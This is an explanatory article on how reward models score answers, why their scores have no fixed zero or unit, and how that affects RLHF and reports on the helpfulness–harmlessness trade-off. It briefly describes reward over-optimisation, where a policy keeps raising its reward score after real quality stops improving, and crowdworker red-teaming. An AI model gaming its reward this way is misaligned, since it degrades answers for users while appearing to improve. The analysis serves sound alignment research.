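# Measuring the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness with unbounded reward scores

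## How a preference model scores answers, and why the score has no fixed bounds

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Companies that offer one as an assistant usually train it to be helpful and harmless. Helpfulness is how well an answer does what the user asked, and harmlessness is how far it avoids causing or assisting harm, both as judged by whoever grades the answers. The two aims agree on most requests, but they conflict when a user asks, for example, which household chemicals give off toxic gas when mixed. A full answer helps a curious or worried user but may also help someone who intends harm.

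Nobody has a formula for helpfulness or harmlessness, so developers train another model to estimate these qualities from human judgements. This preference model, also called a reward model, takes one prompt and one answer and returns a single number, the reward score. The score has no maximum, minimum or fixed zero, so an answer that scores 3.2 may be excellent or dreadful. Measuring how much helpfulness a model lost in exchange for harmlessness requires working with two such scores.

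Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses these scores to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes answers to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### From comparisons to a score

A preference model is trained on comparisons between replies. The AI company Anthropic released two widely used sets of comparisons in 2022, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses 44,000 comparisons from the helpfulness set and 42,000 from the harmlessness set. Each comparison contains the beginning of a conversation between a person and an assistant, two candidate replies for the assistant's next turn, and a label. The label shows which reply a human judged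 more helpful or more harmless, depending on the set, but not how good either reply was.

To turn such choices into numbers, most teams use the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, and sports analysts still use it to rate players from their results. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The model is then

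P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any real number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of 1 point gives about 0.73, a lead of 2 about 0.88 and a lead of 4 about 0.98. Training adjusts the preference model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all comparisons of

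loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The preference model is normally a language model with a different last step. It reads the prompt and the answer, condenses them into a long list of numbers (the hidden state), and uses learned weights to combine that list into a single score, with no step that limits how high or low the score can be.

Unlike a player in a sport, an answer in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other answer, once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts preference data with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. The Arena data it cites cover 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 matches per chatbot. Because a preference dataset has so few comparisons per answer, the network has to predict the score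 from the text, which also lets it score answers that no rater has seen.

Sun and colleagues also state the formula's assumptions: every answer has a fixed true value, each rater perceives that value with some personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Giving each answer a single score also imposes a consistent order, so no set of scores can reproduce the choices of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found a cyclic component in Chatbot Arena votes that was larger than sampling noise would explain.

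### Why zero is arbitrary

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Take any function C(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the answer, and add it to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x).

The term C(x) cancels in the difference r′(x, A) − r′(x, B), so the predicted preferences and the loss don't change. Infinitely many preference models therefore fit the same labels equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason in *Helping or Herding?*.

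So a score of zero has no fixed meaning, such as "acceptable" or "average", and scores on different prompts are not comparable. Suppose a preference model gives two answers to a tax question scores of 3 and 1, and two answers to a question about knives scores of −5 and −7. The knife answers are not necessarily worse. Adding 8 to every score on the knife prompt would make their scores 3 and 1, and the new scores would fit the comparisons in the training data equally well.

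Fang and colleagues state that one fixed reference, such as a rule that all scores sum to zero, determines every score if the comparisons connect all the items. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not connect answers to different prompts, so each prompt's scores have their own free constant. Sun and colleagues argue for asking raters to compare answers across prompts, mainly in the hope of better reward models. Such comparisons would also connect the prompts, but the usual datasets do not contain them.

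A trained network gives C(x) a definite value because the same weights score every prompt, but the labels do not determine that value, and another training run can produce a different one. Eisenstein and colleagues encountered this problem when they combined several preference models into an ensemble, hoping that one model's errors would show up as disagreement with the others. If each model has its own C(x), the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. They added a small penalty on the square of r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected), which pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero. Models trained on labels for single answers ("toxic" or "not toxic") do not need this penalty, since those labels already determine where zero is.

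Some disagreements between preference models do change which answer scores highest. The same team trained 25 preference models per task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each, and their accuracy on held-out comparisons was nearly identical. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers to a prompt, they picked different answers more than half the time. Adding a constant to all 16 scores or changing their unit would not change which answer scored highest, so the models had learned different things about quality from the same labels.

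### What sets the unit

Multiplying every score by a constant changes the predicted preferences. Doubling the scores turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 2, which raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. When raters disagree, at most one of these percentages can match their votes. If 88 raters in 100 choose A over B, the best-fitting lead is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Each further point multiplies the odds of preference by e, about 2.7. Disagreement among raters therefore determines how much one point means, and a team can check this scale by comparing predicted with observed preference rates, as Anthropic did for its 2022 preference models.

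It is a unit of agreement among raters, though, and only indirectly one of quality. In Sun and colleagues' derivation the spread of the raters' noise divides the gap between true values, and the fitted scores absorb it. Xing works this out in more detail with a model in which

observed log-odds = η + β × (true gap in value).

Here η stands for habits such as favouring the first answer or the familiar format, and β for how much attention the rater gives the comparison. If β is the same everywhere and η is zero, the fitted score is the true value times β, so more careful raters produce larger score gaps between the same answers. If β varies between comparisons, a near-even vote may mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw few raters noticed. Collecting more labels does not separate these explanations, because labels can only be used to estimate the product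 of β and the gap in true value. Xing offers this as a simplified model of raters and does not derive it fully from theory. The most direct evidence that attention varies comes from a perceptual task, not from judgements of text. People in that task showed a sixfold spread in how sharply they told items apart. Still, harm is easy to miss in a fluent answer, and there is little reason to expect β to be equal for helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

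When labels never conflict, the scores have no fixed scale. Suppose the preference model puts every chosen answer ahead of every rejected one. A margin of 2 gives a loss of about 0.127, a margin of 4 about 0.018 and a margin of 8 about 0.0003. The ranking is perfect in all three cases, but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Fang and colleagues describe the same effect in tournaments, where the estimated strength of a player who wins every match diverges to infinity. Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates are finite exactly when, however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other.

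Most answers in preference data appear in a single comparison, which they either win or lose, so the comparison alone sets no limit on the gap between the two scores. Because the model uses the same weights to score every answer, similar answers with opposite labels limit the gap somewhat. Such conflicts are common in the helpfulness data, where the largest preference model that Eisenstein and colleagues trained matched the human choice on 71.5% of held-out pairs. However, a large network can memorise much of its training set, and the gaps on memorised pairs stay finite only because of regularisation (any added term that holds the numbers down) and because the developers stop training at some point. Two preference models may rank every pair of answers the same way while one gives scores three times as large, only because it trained for longer.

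### Measuring and limiting extreme scores

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced the growth in scores to the model's hidden states. The score is the product of the length of the final weight vector, the length of the hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between them. The weight vector's length was about 1 at the start of training and still near 1 at the end. In two 3-billion-parameter models, the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers and the variance of that distance both rose throughout training, with a lengthening tail of very large values. Hong and colleagues regard this spread as the main reason preference models do badly on unfamiliar answers.

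Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. As printed, the penalty is the square of the average score over all answers in a training batch, times a small weight λ. This pulls the average towards zero but doesn't limit the margins between chosen and rejected answers. For example, a batch in which every chosen answer scores +50 and every rejected answer scores −50 has an average of zero and incurs no penalty. However, the gradient given in the same paper is proportional to each individual score, which corresponds to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. That penalty does shrink large scores in either direction. The narrower spread of hidden-state lengths that the team measured seems to fit this second penalty better.

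They tested the method with an existing preference model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true human preference. The regularised models agreed with ArmoRM better than plain Bradley-Terry models did, on familiar and unfamiliar prompts and on answers from familiar and unfamiliar language models. A variant loss that stretches margins further did worse than the plain one. So did one that divides out the size of the scores completely, which suggests that the size carries some information. The RM-Bench benchmark sorts pairs of answers by how hard they are to tell apart. On it, 8-billion-parameter preference models chose correctly in the following percentages of pairs:

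| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty buys accuracy on hard pairs with accuracy on easy ones, and the total does not move. Hong and colleagues count this as a gain because, according to the creators of RM-Bench, accuracy on hard pairs is the better guide to how a policy trained on the scores will perform. (The row for λ = 0 is another team's published model, but the trend is just as clear among the three rows below it.)

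They also trained small policies on the scores. With the plain preference model, ArmoRM's rating of the policy stopped improving halfway through training, while the training score kept rising. This is over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward score after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. With the regularised model, both kept rising. In a later run with the 8-billion-parameter preference models, a GPT-4 judge compared each policy's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. After a correction for length, it preferred the policy's answers 9.02% of the time with the regularised model and 8.41% with the plain model. The abstract's "7% increase in win rate" is the relative increase; the difference is 0.6 percentage points. The drop in average answer length, from 2,180 to 1,337, is more striking.

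*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested a similar zero-centring penalty with weights from 0 to 0.1 and left regularisation out of its default training. Published preference models therefore differ in whether anything besides the stopping time limits the size of their scores.

### The RLHF objective and its penalty

A policy that chased the reward score alone would drift towards whatever odd text the preference model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore charges it for moving away from the model it started as. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training looks for the π that maximises

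average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The average is over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β (unrelated to Xing's attention term) sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues caution that this penalty keeps the policy near the starting model but doesn't correct errors in the preference model.

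Doubling every reward score changes the objective to

average of 2r(x, y) − β × KL = 2 × [average of r(x, y) − (β/2) × KL].

The factor of 2 in front makes no difference to which policy comes out best. Doubling the reward is the same as halving the penalty coefficient. The formula for the best policy, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives, has the same property built in:

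π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Reward and penalty enter only as the ratio r/β. Adding C(x) to the scores multiplies the top and the bottom by the same amount and drops out again, a result that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves as a lemma. The arbitrary zero is therefore harmless in this kind of training, and the arbitrary unit is not.

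If the starting model finds two answers equally likely and their scores are 2 points apart, then with β = 1 the trained policy favours the better one by a factor of e², about 7. If the preference model trains longer and the gap grows to 4 points, the factor becomes about 55, even though the raters' judgements haven't changed. No score counts as good enough, because every further point multiplies an answer's odds by the same factor, however high its score already is. Since the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, a published value of β is hard to interpret without their spread. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by training each policy at several penalty strengths and plotting reward against the divergence the policy reached, which depends on the two policies and not on the unit of reward.

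Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work. This is true for picking the best of several finished answers, but under the objective above, stretching the scores changes the policy even though the ranking stays the same.

### Adding a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score

The simplest way to train for both aims is to fit one preference model to each and add the results. Write h for the helpfulness score and s for the harmlessness score, and let the combined reward be

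R(x, y) = h(x, y) + w × s(x, y).

Even at w = 1, which appears to treat the two scores equally, the balance between them depends on the size of each model's score gaps. For the question about toxic gas, suppose a full answer leads a refusal by 2 points on helpfulness and trails it by 1 point on harmlessness. The combined lead is +1, and at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of the full answer over the refusal by 2.7. If the harmlessness model then trains until all its gaps triple, the full answer trails by 3 points on harmlessness, the combined lead is −1, and training divides those odds by 2.7. Training now pushes the policy towards refusing, although the raters, their choices, both rankings and the weight have not changed.

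If s is multiplied by k, w must be divided by k to keep the policy the same. A weight of 1 therefore has no meaning until the units of both scores are fixed. Doubling both terms of R has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty coefficient β. Because neither score has an upper limit, a large enough lead on one can make up for any deficit on the other. Wang and colleagues regard this as the main fault of adding raw rewards.

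The arbitrary zeros don't matter in a plain weighted sum, because C(x) for helpfulness plus w times C(x) for harmlessness is still a function of the prompt alone. They do matter when a method transforms the scores non-linearly. Wang and colleagues' own method passes each score through a log-sigmoid before adding, so it needs a reference answer. Safe RLHF trains its harm score so that zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

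Even if both preference models match their raters' votes perfectly, so that a one-point gap means the same odds of preference on each scale, w = 1 is not neutral. If nine raters in ten prefer the better organised of two recipes, and nine in ten prefer the reply that leaves out a lethal dose, both gaps are 2.2 points and w = 1 weights them equally.

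## Reporting improvement against a baseline

Researchers usually compare a model's reward score with that of a baseline, often the same model before RLHF. Suppose the baseline averages −1.0 on a set of prompts and the trained model averages 0.5, a gain of 1.5 points. Researchers restate such gains as standard deviations, win rates, Elo points, quantiles, percentages or the share of scores above a threshold. One of these measures can show an improvement when another does not.

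### Mean differences

Subtracting the baseline's mean score from the new model's cancels each prompt's arbitrary constant, provided that both models answered the same prompts and the same preference model scored their answers. If the prompts differ, a gain of 1.5 may come entirely from the constants.

Subtracting a baseline score leaves the unit unchanged. For a single pair of answers, a lead of 1.5 means raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer σ(1.5) = 82% of the time, if the preference model is well calibrated. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked this by counting how often raters had chosen the higher-scoring answer at each size of gap. Preference models trained only on helpfulness matched the prediction very well. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly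 under-confident, as raters agreed with them a little more often than the gaps implied. The match also got worse at high scores, which are the scores RLHF trains the policy to reach.

Dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the baseline's scores removes the unit as well, because tripling every score triples both numbers. The standard deviation can be calculated within each prompt or over all answers together. If the baseline's answers to any one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the arbitrary constants of the different prompts have a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation over all answers is √10, or about 3.2. A gain of 1.5 is then 1.5 standard deviations on the first measure but 0.47 on the second, which mostly reflects constants that the labels never determined. The within-prompt figure can also mislead when a baseline gives nearly the same refusal every time, because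 its scores hardly vary and a small change of wording can register as a gain of several standard deviations.

### Win rates

An average gain of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% win rate only if every prompt gains the same 1.5 points. Other patterns with the same average give very different results:

| Change in score | Mean gain | Prompts where the new answer scores higher | Predicted win rate | Elo difference for that win rate |
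|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 on every prompt | 1.5 | 100% | 82% | +261 |
| +5 on half, −2 on half | 1.5 | 50% | 56% | +39 |
| +9 on a quarter, −1 on the rest | 1.5 | 25% | 45% | −34 |

In the last row, raters would prefer the baseline more often than not, although the mean score rose. The win rate can also be higher than the mean suggests. A gain of 4 on nine prompts in ten and a loss of 21 on the tenth also averages 1.5, but the predicted win rate is 88%. This matters for harmlessness because a few disastrous answers barely lower the win rate.

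Mean score and win rate measure improvement differently because an answer's score lead over the baseline is the logarithm of its odds of winning. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that a mean score therefore averages log-odds, whereas a win rate averages probabilities. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 points to its score. Raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, although few users would notice the second change.

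Zhang and Ranganath also prove that only win rates, with or without an increasing function applied to each probability before averaging, are consistent with the comparison data. To be consistent, a measure must rise whenever the probability of being preferred rises, and it must weight each prompt and answer by how often it occurs. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the mean score is one of these measures, with log-odds as the function. The proof therefore does not settle whether 82% or 56% better summarizes the second row's gain, because it leaves open how much a near-certain win should count.

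Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more sceptical of mean scores. They argue that if people only compare answers, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. They also show that a preference model can order pairs of answers almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to the expected true reward.

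"Win rate" has two meanings in this literature. Sriraman and Block count a win whenever one answer has the higher score, and half a win for a tie. The other meaning is the share of human raters' votes a model receives, and those votes are noisy. If a new model scores 0.1 points higher on every prompt, it wins 100% of the time by the first method, but its predicted share of votes is 52%.

Win rates also depend on the opponent. Sriraman and Block mostly use the starting model, but the AlpacaEval benchmark uses a strong fixed opponent such as GPT-4. Against a weak baseline, the win rates of good models are all close to 100%, which hides differences between them. Two models that score 4 and 5 reward points above the baseline beat it 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, but raters who compared them directly would prefer the second 73% of the time.

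### Elo differences

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, spread those high win rates out again. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose between their replies at each turn, then fitted ratings to the results. If Δ is a model's rating minus its opponent's,

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

(The paper prints the exponent without the minus sign, which is right only if Δ is the opponent's rating minus the model's own.) Setting the Elo win rate equal to the sigmoid shows that one point of reward score equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, so a lead of 1.5 equals about 261. Bai and colleagues call win rates, Elo scores and preference-model scores conceptually interchangeable. This is true for one pair of answers, or if the gap is the same on every prompt, but it can fail badly for averages when the gap varies. In the second row of the table, converting the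 mean gain gives 261 Elo points, while converting the predicted win rate gives 39.

Large Elo leads also depend on very few votes. In 100 votes, going from 50 wins to 51 adds about 7 Elo points, and going from 98 wins to 99 adds about 122.

When several models have ratings, the formula also assumes that their advantages add up. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, raters who prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real raters may not follow this pattern, and then a model's rating depends on which models it was compared with. Ratings also don't carry over between studies. Bai and colleagues found smaller Elo gaps than their own earlier paper had reported for comparable models. They attribute this mainly to dropping top-p sampling, which stops a model from choosing unlikely words, and possibly to changes among the crowdworkers.

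### Quantiles among the baseline's answers

A quantile shows where a new answer would rank among the baseline's own answers to the same prompt. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) defines it as the share of baseline answers that score lower, counting ties as half. An answer that outscores 80 of 100 baseline answers has a quantile of 0.8. Adding a constant to the scores, doubling them or applying any other increasing function leaves the ranking unchanged, so the quantile doesn't depend on the scores' zero point or unit. The quantiles of the baseline's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The new model's average quantile is its win rate against the baseline when the higher-scoring answer wins.

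Ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. An answer gets a quantile of 1 whether it scores slightly or far above the baseline's best. Ranks can also make trivial differences look large, because 100 nearly identical refusals with scores between 2.00 and 2.01 still fill the whole range from 0 to 1. Balashankar and colleagues plotted scores against ranks for 100 baseline answers to each of ten helpfulness prompts and found that the relation varied from prompt to prompt. A one-point gain can therefore move an answer past most of the baseline's answers on one prompt and past only a few on another.

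Estimating a quantile also takes many baseline answers. With K of them, the largest error on a prompt stays below

√(ln(2/δ) / 2K)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence this guarantees an error below 0.14 with 100 answers and below 0.43 with 10. An average over many prompts is more precise than any single quantile.

Some teams also train on quantiles. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, define the quantile in nearly the same way, as the share of baseline answers that score no higher. Because the baseline's quantiles are uniform, the normalising number Z(x) in the formula for the best policy becomes β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. The reward also has a maximum, so at β = 0.1 training can multiply the odds of the best possible answer over the worst by at most e^10, about 22,000. There is no limit with raw scores. Balashankar and colleagues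 found that policies trained on quantiles had higher win rates for both helpfulness and harmlessness than policies trained on raw scores, at the same divergence from the starting model.

### Percentages

Adding a constant to every reward score does not change the preferences the scores predict, so the zero point is arbitrary. A percentage change depends on that zero point because it divides the gain by the baseline's score. For example, going from −1.0 to 0.5 is a change of −150%, or +150% if the sign of the baseline is ignored. Adding 5 to every score makes the same gain 37.5% (from 4.0 to 5.5), and adding 1 makes the percentage undefined because the baseline becomes zero.

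### Thresholds and the OPT-350M study

The share of answers that score above a threshold does have a true zero, and readers can understand "66% of answers were helpful" without knowing the scores. But someone has to choose the threshold. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, chose two thresholds by inspecting the output of one preference model.

The study compares four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta: the original, one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and one trained with SFT and then DPO. SFT teaches a model to imitate the answers that raters chose. DPO trains the model directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model. Each version answered 50 prompts containing "kill", "murder" or "rape" from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and 50 random prompts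 from the helpfulness data. One preference model, OpenAssistant's *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, scored every answer.

Its scores typically lay between −10 and +3. After looking through a range of samples, Pant counted an answer to a harmful prompt as harmless if it scored −3 or more, and an answer to an ordinary prompt as helpful if it scored above −2. The results were:

| Model | Harmless answers | Mean score, harmful prompts | Helpful answers | Mean score, ordinary prompts |
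|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | −3.60 | 22% | −2.89 |
| SFT | 48% | −3.52 | 56% | −1.32 |
| DPO | 36% | −3.58 | 46% | −2.35 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | −3.68 | 66% | −1.15 |

For harmlessness, the rate and the mean moved in opposite directions for two of the three trained models. DPO alone raised the mean slightly but lowered the rate, while SFT followed by DPO lowered the mean but raised the rate.

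This disagreement shows, even without the individual scores, that a different threshold could have reversed either harmlessness finding. Summing the difference between two models' shares of answers above a threshold, over all possible thresholds, gives the difference between their mean scores. The DPO model has a higher mean than the original but a smaller share above −3, so its share must be larger at some other threshold. By the same reasoning, SFT followed by DPO must look less harmless than the original at some threshold. The helpfulness results are more robust, since the rate and the mean rose together for all three trained models.

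The harmlessness differences are also very small. With 50 prompts, one answer equals 2 percentage points, and the four rates correspond to 21, 24, 18 and 22 harmless answers. Even if SFT changed the verdict on only three answers, all for the better, chance alone would produce three changes in the same direction one time in four. If SFT changed more verdicts, some for the worse, the evidence for an improvement is weaker still. However, chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise in helpful answers from 11 to 33.

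Pant also reports the changes as percentages of the original model's rates. For SFT followed by DPO, harmlessness rose by 4.76%, which is one extra harmless answer, and helpfulness rose by 200%. The helpfulness figure is so large partly because the original model was rarely helpful. The same change reduced the rate of unhelpful answers by 56%, from 78% to 34%.

Even with more prompts, "44% harmless" would be hard to interpret. Reward scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts, so a threshold of −3 may be strict on one prompt and lenient on the next. For this reason, Wang and colleagues reject a fixed reference score for all prompts. In their experiments, they set a threshold for each prompt from the baseline's answers. Comparing the four models is more defensible than interpreting any one rate, because all four faced the same threshold on each prompt.

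The judge is another source of doubt. OpenAssistant reports that the judge is 69.25% accurate on Anthropic's comparisons, so it disagrees with the human choice on about three pairs in ten. It also gives a single score for general quality rather than separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Pant mentions that some of the original model's answers were empty or irrelevant and that such answers tend to score very low. An empty answer to a question about murder is useless but harms nobody, so the 42% may understate how harmless the original model is.

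### Two aims on two axes

To show both aims at once, researchers plot each model as a point, with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier. By Pant's rates, SFT dominates the original and DPO alone. SFT followed by DPO is more helpful than SFT, 66% against 56%, but less harmless, 44% against 48%, so both are on the frontier. (The paper's abstract describes the combined method as best on all metrics, which its own harmlessness rates contradict.)

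Applying an increasing function to an axis, such as stretching it, does not change which models are on the frontier. Switching to a different measure can, because two models may rank differently by mean score than by rate. SFT followed by DPO dominates the original model by the rates but not by the mean scores, because its mean on harmful prompts is the lowest of the four.

A frontier with several models on it does not show which one to choose. Pant averages the two rates, which gives 55% for the combined method and 52% for SFT. Moving from SFT to the combined method gains 10 points of helpfulness and loses 4 of harmlessness, so SFT is the better choice if a point of harmlessness counts for more than 2.5 points of helpfulness. This exchange rate cannot be read from the plot, partly because the two axes describe different prompts. Assuming the rates are accurate and 1 request in 100 is harmful,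 the combined method gives 990 more helpful answers than SFT in 10,000 requests, and 4 more harmful ones. The choice then depends on whether one of those harmful answers is worse than about 250 unhelpful ones. It probably isn't if the harmful answers are insults, but it very likely is if they are working instructions for a poison.

The shape of the frontier can be misleading for the same reason. A curve often seems to have a bend after which further gains in harmlessness require large losses in helpfulness, and stretching one axis moves that bend.

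Most methods have a setting that shifts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, such as the weight on the harmlessness score, and training at several values gives a curve instead of a point. If one method's curve lies beyond another's everywhere, its advantage does not depend on how the two aims are weighted. A single point from each method often cannot show this, because the points may only reflect different balances. The curves also need to plot one aim against the other. Balashankar and colleagues report Pareto curves, but theirs plot win rate on one aim against divergence from the starting model, so they don't show how much helpfulness is lost for a given gain in harmlessness.

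Instead of training a new model, a developer can send each request at random to one of two existing models on the frontier. The resulting win rates lie on the straight line between the two models' points, so a newly trained model below that line is no improvement over mixing the existing two. Mean scores and threshold rates also follow a straight line, but Elo scores do not. Equally mixing a model that wins 50% of the time with one that wins 90% gives a 70% win rate, which is 147 Elo points above the baseline rather than 191, the midpoint of the two models' Elo scores.

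### What to report with a relative figure

Reports should name the baseline and describe how each model produces its answers, because the method changes the comparison. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a preference model picks the highest-scoring one. Balashankar and colleagues also consider the reverse, in which a hostile user keeps trying and takes the worst of N answers. They calculated that the reward transformations that are optimal or nearly optimal for ordinary win rates are no longer the best choice when each model gets four attempts and is judged on either its best or its worst answer. Harmlessness figures should therefore be reported with the number of attempts. For example, a model that gives a harmful answer 2% of the time has about a 48% chance of giving at least one over 32 independent attempts.

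The source of the prompts matters as much. Pant's harmful prompts all contain one of three violent words, so the harmlessness rates are weak evidence about responses to prompts on fraud, self-harm or poisons. An ordinary question, such as how to kill a weed, could also pass this filter.

Readers also need to know who or what judged the answers, and whether that judge supplied the training reward, since over-optimisation can inflate the training score. Balashankar and colleagues judged their policies with a larger preference model that matched human choices on about 77% of comparisons for each aim. However, it was trained on the same datasets as the training reward, so it may share some of the same mistakes. Language models used as judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the pair. To counter this, Wang and colleagues showed their judge each pair eight times in each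 order and took the majority verdict.

Finally, a mean gain should be reported with the number of prompts and the spread of the gains on individual prompts, where the arbitrary constants have already cancelled. If half the prompts gain 5 points and half lose 2, the mean gain is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 3.5. With 50 prompts, the 95% interval around the mean runs from about 0.5 to 2.5, which looks like a clear improvement. With one human vote per prompt, it would take about 300 votes, not 50, to distinguish the predicted 56% win rate from an even split.

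## Anthropic's 2022 assistant, trained with one preference model for both aims

In April 2022 Anthropic published an account of an assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless. As far as Bai and colleagues knew, nobody had explicitly studied the tension between the two aims before. They trained a single preference model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and used its score as the reward, rather than fitting a separate model to each aim and adding the scores. There was therefore no weight w to choose. The balance between the aims depended instead on how much of each kind of data there was, the mix of prompts in RLHF and, most awkwardly, how the workers made their choices.

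### What the workers chose

Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk. They chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model that offered two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or for help with a text-based job, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. For training, the reply they had not picked in this task counted as the better one.

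Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. When the researchers labelled a sample of about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The interface also recorded how strongly workers preferred one reply to the other, but the team discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

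The replies came from three sources:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, with a preference model picking the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, retrained roughly weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Helpfulness comparisons make up 73% of the total. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons are between unselected replies from the starting model, so the preference model's training data included few examples of a better assistant handling a harmful request.

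### Mixing and reweighting the comparisons

To measure how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the team trained preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of comparisons that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained the same number of comparisons, 42,000. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which the better reply got the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, so the scores' arbitrary zero and unit don't affect it.

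A preference model trained on only one aim scored far below 50%, the level of guessing, on the other, which means it ranked most pairs backwards. This is probably because a model trained only on helpfulness gives high scores to full and willing answers, which tend to be harmful on red-team prompts, while a model trained only on harmlessness gives high scores to cautious answers, which are often useless on ordinary prompts.

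Preference models trained on a mixture did well on both tests, and the larger ones hardly cared what the mixture was. Their average accuracy stayed almost flat across the middle of the range and fell steeply only near the two ends. Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model may learn to recognise which kind of request it has and then score the reply accordingly. This is possible because the two kinds of comparison come from different prompts. The below-chance results therefore show that a rule learned from one kind of request does damage on the other, which is a weaker claim than that no single score can serve both aims. (A 2026 study repeated the experiment with separate reward models; the section on reward models trained for one aim or for both describes it.)

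A further experiment left the mixture alone and changed how much a mistake on each kind of comparison counted:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss, with λ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. (The main text calls these figures losses of accuracy and a caption calls them increases in the error rate. The two descriptions agree if the figures are percentage points.) Accuracy averaged over the two aims was higher at λ = 2 or 3 than at λ = 1, as one might expect, since the average weights both aims equally but the training data are not evenly split between them.

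The weight λ has a different effect from the weight w on a harmlessness score. Raising w always makes harmlessness count for more in the reward, whereas raising λ only puts more emphasis on fitting the harmlessness comparisons when the preference model is trained. If the model has enough capacity to fit both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, raising λ should change its scores little. The small loss at 52 billion parameters is a good sign for the preference model's accuracy, but it also suggests that λ would be a poor control for making the assistant more or less cautious.

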